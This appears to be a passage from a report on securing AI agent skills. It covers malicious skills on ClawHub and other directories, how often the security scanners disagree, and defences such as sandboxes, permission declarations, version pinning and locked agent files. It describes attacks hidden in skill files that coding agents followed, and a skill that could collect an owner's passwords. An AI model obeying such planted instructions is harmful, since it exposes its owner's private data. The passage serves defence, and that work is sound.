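*Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that ClawHub at first required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill, and that twelve such accounts published the 1,184 malicious skills. In February, OpenClaw started sending each new skill to VirusTotal. ClawHub then approved benign skills automatically, blocked malicious ones, and left suspicious ones available with a warning.

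The checks have since become more thorough. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes a process in which NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G look for risks in skills, while VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware. ClawHub's ClawScan then evaluates their findings and whether the skill's permissions fit its purpose. The skill receives a label such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and moderators can hide a listing or ban its publisher. OpenClaw cautions that a pass does not guarantee that a skill is safe. Owners can run the same checks themselves, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages. This would be useful for a skill that an agent finds in a Moltbook post.

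These scanners seldom agree. Xiong and Zhang compared VirusTotal with two other scanners, one that uses a language model and one that searches for suspicious code and text. Of the 24,148 skills that at least one scanner flagged, only 446 were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues found similar disagreement, which they attribute to differences in what each tool examines. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7% of those but 75% of the skills ClawHub judged suspicious. ClawHub's final verdict takes the scanners' results into account, so these percentages don't measure the scanners' accuracy.

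To measure accuracy, Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, the language-model scanner flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25%, and the third scanner 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Their concerns went beyond malware, which is what VirusTotal mainly looks for. The sample came from just 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the percentages may not hold for ClawHub as a whole.

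The results still suggest that a language model can often recognise a doubtful skill when its job is to review the skill, but it may not notice one while doing something else. *SkillGate* cites tests in which coding agents were broadly susceptible to attacks hidden in skill files. An agent should therefore have a separate session review a skill before installing it.

False alarms are also a problem because malicious skills are rare. When Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner on a set in which half the skills were malicious, 80% of the skills it flagged were malicious. On ClawHub, they confirmed only 25% of the flagged skills as malicious, so an agent that rejected every flagged skill would have turned away about three others for each confirmed malicious one.

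Other directories have also hosted harmful skills. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills across ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, three directories that all claimed to have security checks. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that in November 2026, a harmful copy of a popular coding skill was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 487 public code repositories still carried the malware after the attacker's first account was gone.

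### What unattended installation would require

An owner who lets an agent install skills on its own needs protection that works even when every scanner has missed something. The best option is to limit what a skill can reach. The podcast skill needs the text of the newsletter, a program that produces speech, and a folder for the result. If it runs in a sandbox with only these, it can't reach the physician's passwords, even if it contains a hidden instruction to collect them. VirusTotal recommends such sandboxes, with outgoing connections blocked unless the owner has approved them. But someone has to work out what each skill needs, and the skill will fail if they leave something out.

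Authors could make this easier by listing the access their skills require, as Eudaemon_0 proposed in a post, but few had done so by June. Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub's skills for signs of privileged access, such as running commands or using the network. Of the 153,986 signs they found, only 450 came from formal declarations and the rest from patterns in the text. A directory could reject skills without a declaration, but this would exclude many useful ones until their authors added one.

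Scanning is still a useful first filter, and it takes little of the owner's time. But in May, an agent that accepted only skills with a clean verdict would have rejected 38% of those on ClawHub. It might well have rejected the podcast skill, which reads email and runs programs. Asking the owner about each doubtful case would keep more skills available, but the agent would no longer be installing them unattended.

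The agent should also keep the exact version that passed the checks and repeat the checks before any update. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied skills and added malicious code later, so a check at installation would have found nothing wrong. These precautions also delay useful repairs.

Signatures would let an agent confirm who published a skill and that nobody had changed it since. Koc and colleagues describe signing as a proposal that ClawHub had not yet implemented. A signature can't show that a skill is harmless, because attackers can sign skills too. Verifying publishers' identities would help more, but it would make it harder for newcomers to contribute, and an agent could probably publish only through its owner. Jiang and colleagues discuss trust tiers as a compromise, in which skills from less trusted sources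 run with less access.

The files that shape the agent's behavior, such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, also need protection. VirusTotal advises owners to lock them by default and review every change. This would stop a skill from leaving instructions there, but it would also stop the agent from adding its own lessons. An owner could let the agent keep lessons in a separate notes file and approve the ones worth making permanent, but this would slow both useful and harmful learning.

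None of these measures shows that a skill is useful. That requires testing the skill on sample tasks, as SkillClaw does each night, which takes computing time and needs results that someone can judge.

With all this in place, the physician could reasonably let his agent try a stranger's podcast skill overnight, since the worst likely outcome is a bad recording. But a skill for paying bills or answering patients needs access to money or private messages, so a sandbox would offer much less protection, and the physician should approve the skill himself.
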